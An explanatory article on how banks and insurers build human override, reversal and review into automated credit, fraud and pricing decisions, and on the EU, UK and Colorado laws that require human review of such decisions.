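# Designing human override into automated lending, fraud and insurance pricing decisions

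## What an override is and how automated decisions reach the customer

In an override, an authorised person replaces an automated recommendation or decision with a different one. In banking and insurance, overrides apply to software that decides, or advises staff on, who gets a loan, which card payments go through and what a policy costs. This software works from limited data and is sometimes wrong about a person. The further a decision has progressed before someone notices a mistake, the harder the mistake is to correct.

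### The path of a loan application

Suppose a woman on parental leave, whose income has dropped by half, applies online for an unsecured loan of $12,000. The bank's software combines her answers on the form with a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments from lenders and sells them to other lenders. A scoring model then turns this information into a number. The simplest kind, an application score, adds up points for each answer (time in the job, time at the address, renting or owning, income), as *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) explains. That source is a chapter, dated March 2007, of the manual for credit card examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the main US bank supervisors.

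A score mainly ranks people by risk. The bank picks a cut-off score and will not lend to anyone below it. A lower cut-off brings in more customers and more bad loans, so the bank sets it according to how much loss it will accept. Suppose this bank's cut-off is 200 points and the applicant scores 194 because of the lost income.

The software also applies rules on loan amounts, pricing and credit standards. *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, lists four usual results for an application: auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. The automatic results take effect without human review and cover most unsecured loans. A recommended approve or decline generally goes to a member of staff. Secured loans usually get some human review because someone has to consider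 the collateral.

A recommendation is the output of a model or rule set before it takes effect. A reviewer is a person who examines a case and has authority to override the recommendation, and the referral band is the range of scores or conditions that sends a case to a reviewer. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes how German lenders use a traffic-light version of this arrangement, in which green approves, red rejects and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff can see the scores but have no say in green or red cases. One adviser told the researchers about parents on leave who had looked ineligible for a mortgage until a caseworker agreed to process the application by hand. Most of the software in use applied fixed if-then rules, and adaptive AI was still uncommon in credit checks.

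If the applicant's bank refers scores from 190 to 209 to an analyst, the analyst receives her application, which scored 194, with a recommendation to decline. The analyst reads a letter from her employer confirming that she will return at full pay in four months, and approves the loan.

The approval then goes to other systems. One writes the approval letter, another sends the money, and a third opens an account with the contract terms and starts billing. The bank then reports the loan to the credit bureaus, usually once a month. A downstream system is any system, firm or process that acts on a decision, and each may hold its own copy of the outcome.

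### Card payments and insurance quotes

A card payment passes through a similar chain in a fraction of a second. The shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the customer's bank, which approves or declines it (Visa, 2026). The network can attach a fraud score to the request. Mastercard's *Risk decisioning* gives a response time of 125 milliseconds for the company's scoring product, and Visa has said it can check more than 500 risk attributes in about one millisecond. The customer's bank uses the score to approve, decline or flag the payment for follow-up. No reviewer can work at that speed, so people can usually dispute a fraud flag only after it has taken effect. The bank's action is usually temporary, either a refused payment or a hold that it can lift once the customer confirms the purchase.

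To quote a price, insurance software typically starts from a base premium and multiplies it by factors for the driver's age, area, past claims and so on. For example, a $600 base premium with factors of 1.2 and 0.9 gives $648. In many US states the insurer has to file these rating rules with the regulator, and for some products the regulator must approve them before use. An underwriter who finds $648 unfair therefore can't simply type in $600, but can check whether the software put the customer in the right class or whether one of the filed discounts applies.

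### Overrides and reversals

When the analyst approves the $12,000 loan, the bank has not yet acted on the recommended decline, so this is a plain override. If the bank had already declined the applicant and sent the letter, approving the loan would be a reversal, which is an override made after the decision has taken effect. Someone must then also undo or correct the consequences of the original decision.

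Lenders classify overrides by direction. A low-side override approves an applicant whom the model would decline, and is named for the score being on the low side of the cut-off. A high-side override declines an applicant whom the model would approve. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the same 2007 manual, notes that this generally happens when damaging information comes to light. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, defines the two types by risk instead of score, as accepting a risk that the system rejects or rejecting one that it accepts. This definition also works where there is no cut-off, as with a list of fraud rules.

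The FDIC also sorts overrides by reason. An informational override is based on information the score left out, like the employer's letter. A policy override applies a special rule that management has set for a type of application. An intuitional override is based on judgment alone. A colleague who later reviews whether an override was sound can check the letter or whether the rule applied, but has little evidence for judging a hunch.

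The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change, and it needs a separate count for each direction. If a bank has 4,000 applicants below the cut-off and 6,000 at or above it, and reviewers approve 120 of the first group and decline 300 of the second, its low-side override rate is 3% and its high-side rate is 5%. The combined rate of 4.2% would not show that reviewers changed recommended approvals more often than recommended declines. When a system shows a yellow light without a recommendation, the analyst makes the first decision and has nothing to override. Two banks with identical practices can report different rates if only one counts such cases.

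### Corrections, exceptions, appeals and shutdowns

People often use "override" for four other things, each of which needs a different remedy.

Correcting wrong data is different from overriding a decision. If the credit bureau's report lists a debt that the applicant paid off years ago, the right response is to fix the record and score her again. Her new score might be 215, high enough for the loan to be approved without anyone disagreeing with the model. An override would also get her the loan, but the false debt would stay on her record, where the next lender would see it.

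Errors can also return after they are corrected. In *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Equifax, a credit bureau that handles about 765,000 disputes a month, had in some instances let lenders upload batch files that overwrote information it might already have corrected. Deleted debts could also reappear after being sold to a new collector, because Equifax blocked a returning item only if certain fields matched the old entry almost exactly. Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings.

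A policy exception is a departure from the lender's own written rules, whatever the score. If the bank's policy caps personal loans at five years and a manager grants six to an applicant with an excellent score, the manager has made an exception but not an override. The analyst who approved the woman on parental leave may have made an override without an exception, if the policy allows for confirmed future income. Even supervisors use the terms inconsistently. The FDIC's chapter on scoring describes overrides as "exceptions" to the scoring parameters, while its chapter on underwriting treats policy exceptions under a separate heading and expects them to be rare where approval is automated.

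An appeal is a customer's request for a review, after which the firm may reverse, correct or confirm the first decision. Many overrides happen without an appeal, such as when an analyst changes a decision in the referral queue before the applicant has heard anything. A firm that counts appeals therefore learns how often customers complain, but little about how often its reviewers disagree with the software.

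Switching off or restricting a whole model changes all future decisions but doesn't correct past ones. The current US guidance for banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, discusses limits on a model's use, overlays (adjustments on top of its output), recalibration and redevelopment. It sets no enforceable standards, and its definition of a model excludes purely rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A traffic-light system made of if-then rules could therefore fall outside the guidance and still turn down thousands of people. The OCC's 2021 handbook also lists 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring as a reference, but the agencies withdrew that document when they issued the 2026 guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance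 for Banks* (2026).

A run of overrides in the same direction is a good reason to review the model. If analysts keep approving parents on leave whom the model declined, the model probably handles temporary drops in income badly, and fixing that would help applicants who never reach an analyst.

### Why reversing is harder than deciding

A decision comes from one place, but to reverse it a firm has to find everything that acted on it. If a bank declines an applicant on Monday and an analyst disagrees on Friday, the applicant has already received a letter and may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. If the bank approved her and later changes its decision, the money is already in her account under a signed contract. If an insurer has issued a policy, the customer may have cancelled the old one. The firm cannot undo some of these effects and can only offset them with a compensating action,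 such as a refund or a corrected letter.

It is often unclear who could list everything that needs undoing. HIIG found that no individual or institution involved in German lending had a complete view of the automated process, and that this caused the most trouble when a special case needed human intervention. A reviewer needs a decision record, which stores the history of the case, including the inputs, the model version, the recommendation, and each decision with who made it, when and why. Equifax had no comparable record for disputes. According to the CFPB, anyone who wanted to know how an earlier dispute had ended had to piece the answer together from several systems.

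Even a completed override may not last. Suppose the analyst's approval is recorded only in a notes field, and a nightly job recalculates the decision on every open application from its score. Because the applicant's score of 194 is below the cutoff of 200, the job changes the status back to "declined" without notifying anyone.

Something close to this happened at Bank of America, on a much larger scale. The bank ran prepaid cards for people receiving unemployment benefits, and until late September 2020 its investigation of a reported unauthorised transaction could include checking cash machine footage or contacting the cardholder. It then replaced those steps with an automated fraud filter for any claim that met one of three indicators. CFPB's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A* (2022) recounts that the bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 older claims from Californians that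 it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings. *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reports that the OCC ended its own companion order in June 2026. The filter undid ordinary human decisions rather than overrides, but the design fault is the same in both cases, because the automated run did not treat a person's decision as final.

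### What review costs

Having people check more decisions before they take effect catches errors that would otherwise lead to troublesome reversals, but it adds work and delay. If a bank with 10,000 applications a month widens its referral band so that 15% of them go to an analyst instead of 5%, analysts have 1,000 more files to review. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 333 hours, roughly the working month of two analysts. All 1,000 applicants wait in a queue, including those the software would have decided correctly. The OCC observes that many bank managers prefer to send as many applications as possible through the automatic routes, for cost and efficiency.

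The extra hours are useful only if the reviewers do better than the software on the cases they see. A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation against the evidence (automation bias) or sign off without properly examining the case (rubber-stamping), and then the review only delays the decision. The bank may also struggle to tell whether its reviewers do better, because a declined applicant never gets the chance to repay or default. This problem is known as selective labels.

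Review also makes treatment less uniform, because two analysts can read the same employer's letter and reach different answers. Perspectives, an older Federal Reserve publication, says that overrides widen access to credit but warns that using them inconsistently can amount to unlawful discrimination. The FDIC is concerned about control and equates a high volume of overrides with having no cut-off score, though it accepts a temporary rise while staff learn to trust a new system. That comparison is fair for a bank whose reviewers mostly follow hunches, but it seems too strong if they have good information that the model lacks.

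A case that leaves the automatic route has to pass between people, and sometimes between organisations, and can get stuck along the way. An internal Bank of America presentation from September 2020 said that finding real fraud would take "a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable." The bank still froze the accounts its fraud filter had flagged. For nearly six months, it generally told Californians with frozen accounts to prove their identity again through the state's employment agency, which it had not warned about the filter. In August 2020, the month before the freezes began, that agency was answering and resolving 1% of its incoming calls. Cardholders went weeks, in some cases months, without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

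## What the law requires when a person asks for human review

Customers sometimes have a legal right to human review of an automated decision. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, that right covers significant decisions that a firm makes without real human involvement. In the US state of Colorado, from 1 January 2027, it will cover adverse decisions that software materially influenced, even if an employee made them. A bank whose analysts review every application before declining it could therefore fall outside the EU and UK rules but still have to offer its Colorado customers another review.

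### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer has explicitly consented. Where the firm relies on the contract or on consent, the customer has the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 12, the firm has one month to tell her what it has done about her request, and can take up to two more months if requests are complex or numerous.

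A lender can comply in two ways. It can have an analyst make each decision before it takes effect, so that the decision is not solely automated. Or it can automate the decision under one of the exceptions and have a person review it if the customer objects. The second way takes analyst time only on contested files, but each successful challenge reverses a decision that has already taken effect.

If the lender relies on an analyst, the analyst must have real influence on the decision. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch law blog hosted by Leiden University, cite the European regulators' guidelines and conclude that human intervention must be more than symbolic. The guidelines call for someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An analyst who sees only a score of 194 and a red light would probably not meet this standard.

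In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to firms that only supply scores (C-634/21). A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation, and it usually could not give one because it does not know how the bureau calculated the score.

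The judges set no threshold for "strongly". They relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. In the earlier example, the bank's analysts approved 120 of 4,000 applicants below the cut-off and declined the other 97%. That looks bad for the bank, but analysts could reach the same rate either by following the score or by examining each file and finding that the score was right. The bank can show which happened only if the decision record lists what the analyst read and why she agreed, so she needs to give reasons for confirming a recommendation as well as for overriding one.

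The ruling also splits the remedy between two firms. The bureau may have to provide human intervention on the score, but only the bank can grant the loan, and it can't change the bureau's score. A customer could persuade the bureau to raise her score and still have a decline on file at the bank, unless the bank has a process for reopening applications when a score changes.

### What the Uber cases add

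Uber's treatment of drivers has produced some of the best-known decisions on Article 22. WageIndicator's *April 2023* recounts a case in which Uber notified drivers, without any personal contact, that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their part amounted to little more than a symbolic act. An analyst who clicks through a queue of recommended declines is in a similar position.

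The much larger case of 2026 is less informative about nominal review. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* dates the decision to 17 August. Uber's systems had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) describes the fault as a lack of "adequate human review", which suggests that there had been some. But CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' complaints, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the finding rested on "the complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore does not establish how much review is enough.

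The Dutch data protection authority's fine against Uber bears on how banks handle fraud flags, because the authority treated even a temporary suspension as a significant decision. Drivers lost their Uber income while suspended, much as a customer loses the use of her money when a bank freezes her account. The conduct at issue took place from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped it. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* also reports that Uber has appealed and that no court has given a final ruling.

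### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how AI systems are designed and run, whether or not a customer complains. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the firm that develops the system, must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias. Those people must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation, and to stop the system.

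Article 26 requires the deployer, the firm that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell customers that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, although banks and insurers keep theirs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

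The AI Act does not entitle a customer to a new decision. Article 86 lets her obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but she still needs Article 22 of the GDPR to have a person reconsider it. The power to reverse in Article 14 applies only to the system's output. A button that changes an application from "declined" to "approved" might therefore satisfy Article 14 even if the decline letter and everything else that followed remain unchanged.

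The Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III, point 5) includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except those for detecting financial fraud, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the list. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so the if-then credit checks that HIIG found at most German lenders may not be covered. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies equally to simple rules and neural networks.

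The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. This gives lenders sixteen more months to build the override controls. They already need reviewers in place, however, because Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

### The United Kingdom

On 5 February 2026, Britain replaced the Article 22 it inherited from the EU with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. A lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let software decide alone. It can do so on most lawful grounds if it tells customers about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matters most to life and health insurers.

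A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, but this wording could lead them to a similar conclusion. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK privacy regulator, published draft guidance on meaningful human involvement on 31 March 2026. Under Article 22D, ministers can also make regulations on what does or doesn't qualify.

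The change gives British lenders less reason to have analysts nominally approve decisions that software makes. Under the old rule, a firm that was unsure whether an exception applied could add that step and call the decision human. It can now acknowledge that the software decides and have its analysts spend their time on customers who object.

### Colorado's right to reconsideration

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) passed within two weeks of its introduction and became law on 14 May, replacing a 2024 statute on AI discrimination that never took effect. The law firm Cooley notes that the new act drops the old duties to assess each system's impact and run a risk management programme, but also drops the exemption for banks and credit unions. Lenders can no longer assume that federal or state bank supervision exempts them.

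The act applies when a system's output, such as a score or recommendation, is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Suppose the analyst reads the file of the woman on parental leave, agrees with the low score and declines her. In Germany the bank could argue that a person made that decision, but in Colorado the applicant would have the same rights as if no one had read the file. A worse price can also count as an adverse outcome, but only if it is likely to materially limit the customer's access to the service or otherwise fundamentally alter it.

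Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the lender must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and explain the customer's rights. She can ask how to correct inaccurate data, and can request human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado's general privacy law has exceptions for financial firms, but some of them do not apply to this correction right, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). A customer can use the right to have a false debt corrected, but not to make the bank change the score the model gave her.

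Under the act's definition of meaningful human review, the reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its weaknesses, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors that produced the output. A lender that buys its model will need much of this information from the vendor. The developer has to provide instructions for human review where applicable, but does not have to hand over source code or model weights.

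The act sets no deadline for the review itself, which is a serious gap for a customer who needs the loan now. A lender could send its notice on day 30, receive a request for review the next day and take three months to complete it without breaching any time limit in the act.

In practice, the act will mostly affect lending and bank accounts, because two exclusions limit how it applies to much of fraud prevention and insurance. Activities related to fraud prevention technology are not consequential decisions under the act, so a customer whose payment a bank blocks will usually have no right to review under it. An insurer subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms and outside data in insurance automatically counts as compliant with the act in its insurance business.

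Lenders already send credit denial notices under federal law. Colorado's act lets them use the federal notice instead of a new one only if it also meets Colorado's requirements, so a lender would have to add the software's role and how to reach a reviewer. Cooley describes the act a little more loosely, as simply allowing the substitution.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in the version filed on 11 August, would also require the notice to describe what any human reviewer did. If a score was among the principal reasons, the notice would have to disclose it and identify the data behind it. Citing "internal standards or policies" would not be specific enough. To write such a notice, a lender needs a decision record that keeps the score, the inputs and the reviewer's actions in a form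 that a letter-writing system can use.

### Is review workable in high-volume credit?

Business groups object most to the detail of the rules. The law firm Seyfarth reads the August draft as turning human review into a staffed, documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible. The draft also lists factors for judging when review is commercially reasonable. The state published an interim draft on 6 October, and Crenshaw (2026) responded for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw argues that the rule on human review is still more prescriptive than the statute, which Crenshaw describes as requiring only a trained person with authority to override. This description omits half of the statute's definition, which also requires the reviewer to consider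 primary evidence and not default to the output.

Crenshaw has a better point about the draft's test for whether software influenced a decision. The draft presumes influence whenever the decision-maker reviewed an output about the customer and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw says this penalises accuracy, because an analyst who reaches the same answer independently would trigger the presumption. But the presumption leads only to a notice and a possible second review, and the lender can rebut it with evidence from the time of the decision, such as proof that the analyst independently examined substantial information. A lender with good records on its SCHUFA problem would already have most of that evidence.

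Crenshaw would also exempt threshold checks and if-then rules from the act, because they exercise no discretion. This seems an odd place to draw the line. An applicant who misses a rigid cutoff by six points because of a temporary drop in income is among those who would gain most from human review.

The workload depends largely on how many people ask for a review. If the bank with 10,000 applications a month declines all 4,000 applicants below the cut-off, and one in twenty of them requests a review that takes 20 minutes, the work comes to about 67 hours a month, less than half of one analyst's time. If half of them ask, it takes about 667 hours, or four analysts. Crenshaw complains that the state has published no quantitative estimate of the cost to businesses, and one would help here. The phrase "commercially reasonable" presumably gives lenders some protection when many people ask, and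 may let them treat a $300 store card differently from a $12,000 loan.

Another objection concerns fair lending. Only people who ask will get a second look, and they may differ in income, language or confidence from those who don't. Reviewers may also be inconsistent, a risk noted in the Federal Reserve's publication. These concerns seem to be a good reason to write down what evidence can change a decision, and to check who asks and who succeeds. They are a weaker reason to refuse review, because refusing it to everyone would not help the people who don't ask.

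EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in urging Colorado to strengthen the rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banking and technology groups asked for revisions at the hearing on 26 October, citing conflicts with existing laws and the short time for implementation.

### Where the Colorado rules stand

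According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication, a grace period or staged dates. The office offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms come into compliance. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the law's effective date. The statute defines meaningful review, so lenders can train reviewers to that definition before the rules are final.

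The litigation also gives them little reason to wait. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court stayed its enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general. According to the National Law Review, many of xAI's claims are moot now that the legislature has removed the discrimination duties at the centre of the case.

Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which creates no new right for customers to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that a company gets 60 days to cure a violation that can be cured. The attorney general can skip that step for knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

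### Building one process for several laws

A lender that works in several of these places can run a single review process, but it has to track deadlines that start from different events. Colorado allows 30 days from the decision, while the GDPR allows one month from the customer's request. If a bank declines someone in Colorado on 4 January, the notice is due by 3 February. If a customer in Germany asks for human intervention on 10 February, the bank has until 10 March to report what it has done. The decision record therefore needs both dates, because a queue sorted only by decision date will miss deadlines.

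Colorado's three-year retention period is a minimum, while the GDPR lets a firm keep personal data only as long as it needs to. A bank subject to both that keeps every file indefinitely to satisfy Colorado would risk breaching the GDPR.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Reviewer's powers | Records required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | One month from the request to report action taken, extendable by two | Authority and competence to change the decision after considering all relevant data | Enough to demonstrate compliance, with no fixed period |
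| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027) | Use of a high-risk system, such as credit scoring or life and health insurance pricing; no customer request needed | None for individual review | Disregard, override or reverse an output; stop the system | Automatic logs for at least six months; banks and insurers follow financial services law |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | None in these articles | Intervene when a customer asks, and deal with representations and challenges | Enough to demonstrate compliance, with no fixed period |
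| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Adverse outcome that software materially influenced, even if a person decided; fraud prevention excluded | Notice within 30 days of the decision; none for the review | Approve, modify or override, where review is commercially reasonable | Records showing compliance, for at least three years from the decision |

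## Choosing which decisions a person reviews, and when

Some customers have a legal right to a human reviewer, but firms decide which other cases a person should see. A bank with 1,000 applications a day can't have an analyst read them all, so it has to choose which ones the analyst reads and whether that happens before or after the customer is told the decision. Both choices depend on how likely the software is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo.

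### Four times to review a decision

A reviewer can examine a case before the decision takes effect, during a provisional period when the firm can still back out cheaply, or after the customer asks for a review. The reviewer can also study aggregate results, such as the decline rate for each type of applicant, instead of individual cases.

| Time of review | Delay for the customer | Cost of undoing | Errors it can catch |
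|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision takes effect | Every referred customer waits, including those the software judged correctly | None | Wrong approvals and wrong declines, if the bank refers the case and the file shows the problem |
| During a provisional period | As long as the hold lasts | Low until the period ends, then often high | Errors that a reviewer can spot before the deadline |
| After a customer's request | None at first, then weeks for those who ask | High, because other systems have already acted | Errors that hurt the customer and that she notices and contests |
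| Over aggregate results | None | High, because the firm may have to reopen many cases at once | Patterns that no single file reveals |

Having a person review a decision before it takes effect can take it out of the UK rules on automated decision-making (ADM). According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of the draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the reviewer must be involved before the firm applies the decision to the customer and while it can still change. This applies to every decision the firm wants to treat as human, so if a bank reviews only one in fifty declined applications, the other forty-nine are still automated decisions.

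A provisional period suits decisions that can't wait for a full review but would be hard to reverse later. A bank could approve a loan in the evening and hold the payout until an analyst reads the file in the morning. Payments allow much less time. In Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, a transfer settles within seconds and the paying bank can't reverse it. But the bank can first hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, as Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues explain in *PixSim* (2026). The money moves quickly after settlement. In one case from a central bank training course, the first accounts forwarded it two to four minutes after receiving it. In 2025 the official recovery process returned only 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims.

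The firm also has to decide what happens if the hold runs out before anyone reviews the case. PixSim, a computer simulation of the Brazilian system, lets the transfer go through, following the regulations, so an alert protects customers only if someone reviews it in time. Refusing the transfer by default would stop more fraud but also block honest customers' transfers whenever the team fell behind.

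Review on request lets the customer supply evidence the software never had, such as the employer's letter in the parental leave example. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, says the reviewer should consider such evidence along with the original data. It also applies the GDPR's one-month deadline, which the new UK articles don't mention. The ICO says that if reviewers regularly change contested decisions, the system may be faulty. A low rate of changes is weaker evidence that the system is sound, because few people appeal against a loan the bank should never have offered them.

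Reviewing decisions in aggregate can reveal faults that are hard to see when each decision looks reasonable on its own. An analyst who reads one declined application from a parent on leave sees a low income and a low score. A report showing that the bank declines nearly all such parents suggests a problem with the model. However, the bank may discover the problem late. If it checks the figures monthly and a faulty rule turns away ten people a day, it could have about 300 decisions to reopen.

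Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use the term "human-on-the-loop" for this kind of supervision, in which people monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong. They recommend it for fraud detection because it doesn't slow operations. But they also describe it as suitable for low-risk systems, and a system that freezes bank accounts is not low-risk. The ICO gives an account freeze as an example of a decision that can be significant. Monitoring alone may be enough for a declined card payment that the customer can retry a minute later, but someone whose account is frozen needs a reviewer who can unfreeze it.

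A sensible rule is to have a person review a decision before it takes effect if it would be hard to undo, and afterwards if waiting would do more harm than reversing a mistake. An analyst would then review a $12,000 loan before it is paid out, but a small change to a credit limit after it is made. Most firms will need to combine several kinds of review. A lender might have analysts read borderline loan applications before deciding, review other cases on request, and check overall results across all applicants.

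### How German lenders choose cases

Under the traffic-light scheme in German consumer lending, a person reviews some cases first. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied the scheme in *Crediting Humans* through a roundtable of 13 experts and 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors and staff of SCHUFA and the financial regulator. The study covers loans up to about €1 million. Participants described how the process works, but the study did not test whether the reviewed decisions turned out better.

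In yellow cases, where the software can't produce a clear recommendation, the loan officer contacts a risk analyst, who considers criteria the software did not use and can decide largely independently of it. Züger and colleagues see this as good practice because the system itself flags uncertain cases for human review.

Other applications need a person because the entry form has no place for the relevant facts. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the rating system classed him as having no income. Another banker complained that online forms have no free-text field where a customer could explain such circumstances. Branch staff sometimes took these applications out of the automated process and handled them manually.

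The two accounts of this research differ on how much freedom those staff have. HIIG's shorter report says that front-desk staff have no say in green or red cases, while Züger and colleagues write that bank staff can depart from a recommendation, or bypass the system, in special circumstances. The difference matters to the man with the severance payment because his missing income could easily produce a confident red light. If only yellow cases reach an analyst, nobody would find out about the payment.

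A referral band defined only by score therefore misses some of the people who would benefit most from review. The woman on parental leave scored 194, inside the bank's band of 190 to 209. With a slightly shorter job history, she might have scored 185, and the software would have declined her automatically despite the same letter from her employer. A bank can add other conditions for referral, such as a recent change in income or a type of income that is rare in the model's training data. Applicants could also tick a box on the online form labelled "my income is about to change" to have their application sent to an analyst.

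More human discretion doesn't always help the applicant. One adviser told the researchers about colleagues who turned down a sound business customer because another firm in the same sector had once defaulted. A financial researcher described a lender that would reject an application that looked good if the employee had a bad gut feeling. The study did not collect the field data needed to tell whether loan officers' overrides improve on the model.

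### What a review is worth

A bank can estimate the value of reviewing a case, V, by adding up what the reviewer is likely to save and subtracting what the review is likely to cost:

V = p·r·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c − D

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, r is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong one, and L is the loss that the correction avoids. The chance that the reviewer reverses a correct recommendation is f, and M is the loss this causes. The labour costs c and the delay costs D. L should include the customer's losses as well as the bank's, because a bank that counts only its own lost interest will undervalue the review of declined applicants.

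Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong recommendations (r), saving $900 each time (L), and wrongly overturns 5% of correct ones (f), losing $600 each time (M). Each review also costs $25 in labour (c) and $10 in delay (D). If a recommendation has a 15% chance of being wrong, the reviewer saves $81 on average by correcting errors and loses $25.50 by creating new ones, so the review is worth $20.50 after labour and delay. If the chance of an error is only 5%, the reviewer saves $27 and loses $28.50, so the review does slightly more harm than good even before labour and delay, which bring the total loss to $36.50.

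Setting V to zero gives the break-even point:

p = (f·M + c + D) / (r·L + f·M) = 65 / 570 ≈ 0.114

The bank should therefore review cases like these when the chance of an error is above about 11.4%.

Simpler versions of the formula can recommend far too much review. In its proof, *Act or Escalate?* (2026) uses a single cost of escalation and refers a case whenever that cost is below the expected cost of an error. With $35 for labour and delay and a $900 loss, that rule would refer every case with more than a 3.9% chance of error. Most of the difference from the fuller formula comes from leaving out the reviewer's mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which covers software that reads financial documents, includes the errors that remain after review and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits all cases, because losses, review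 costs and reviewers' skill vary.

Reviewing some cases would lose money at any threshold. If a mistake on a small store card costs $50, a review costs $35, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, each review saves at most $30 on average, even if every decision reviewed is wrong. The law may still require a review if the customer asks for one.

Better accuracy alone doesn't justify a review either. In the loan example, review at p = 0.10 would cut the error rate from 10% to 8.5% but lose $8 a case. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the referred cases.

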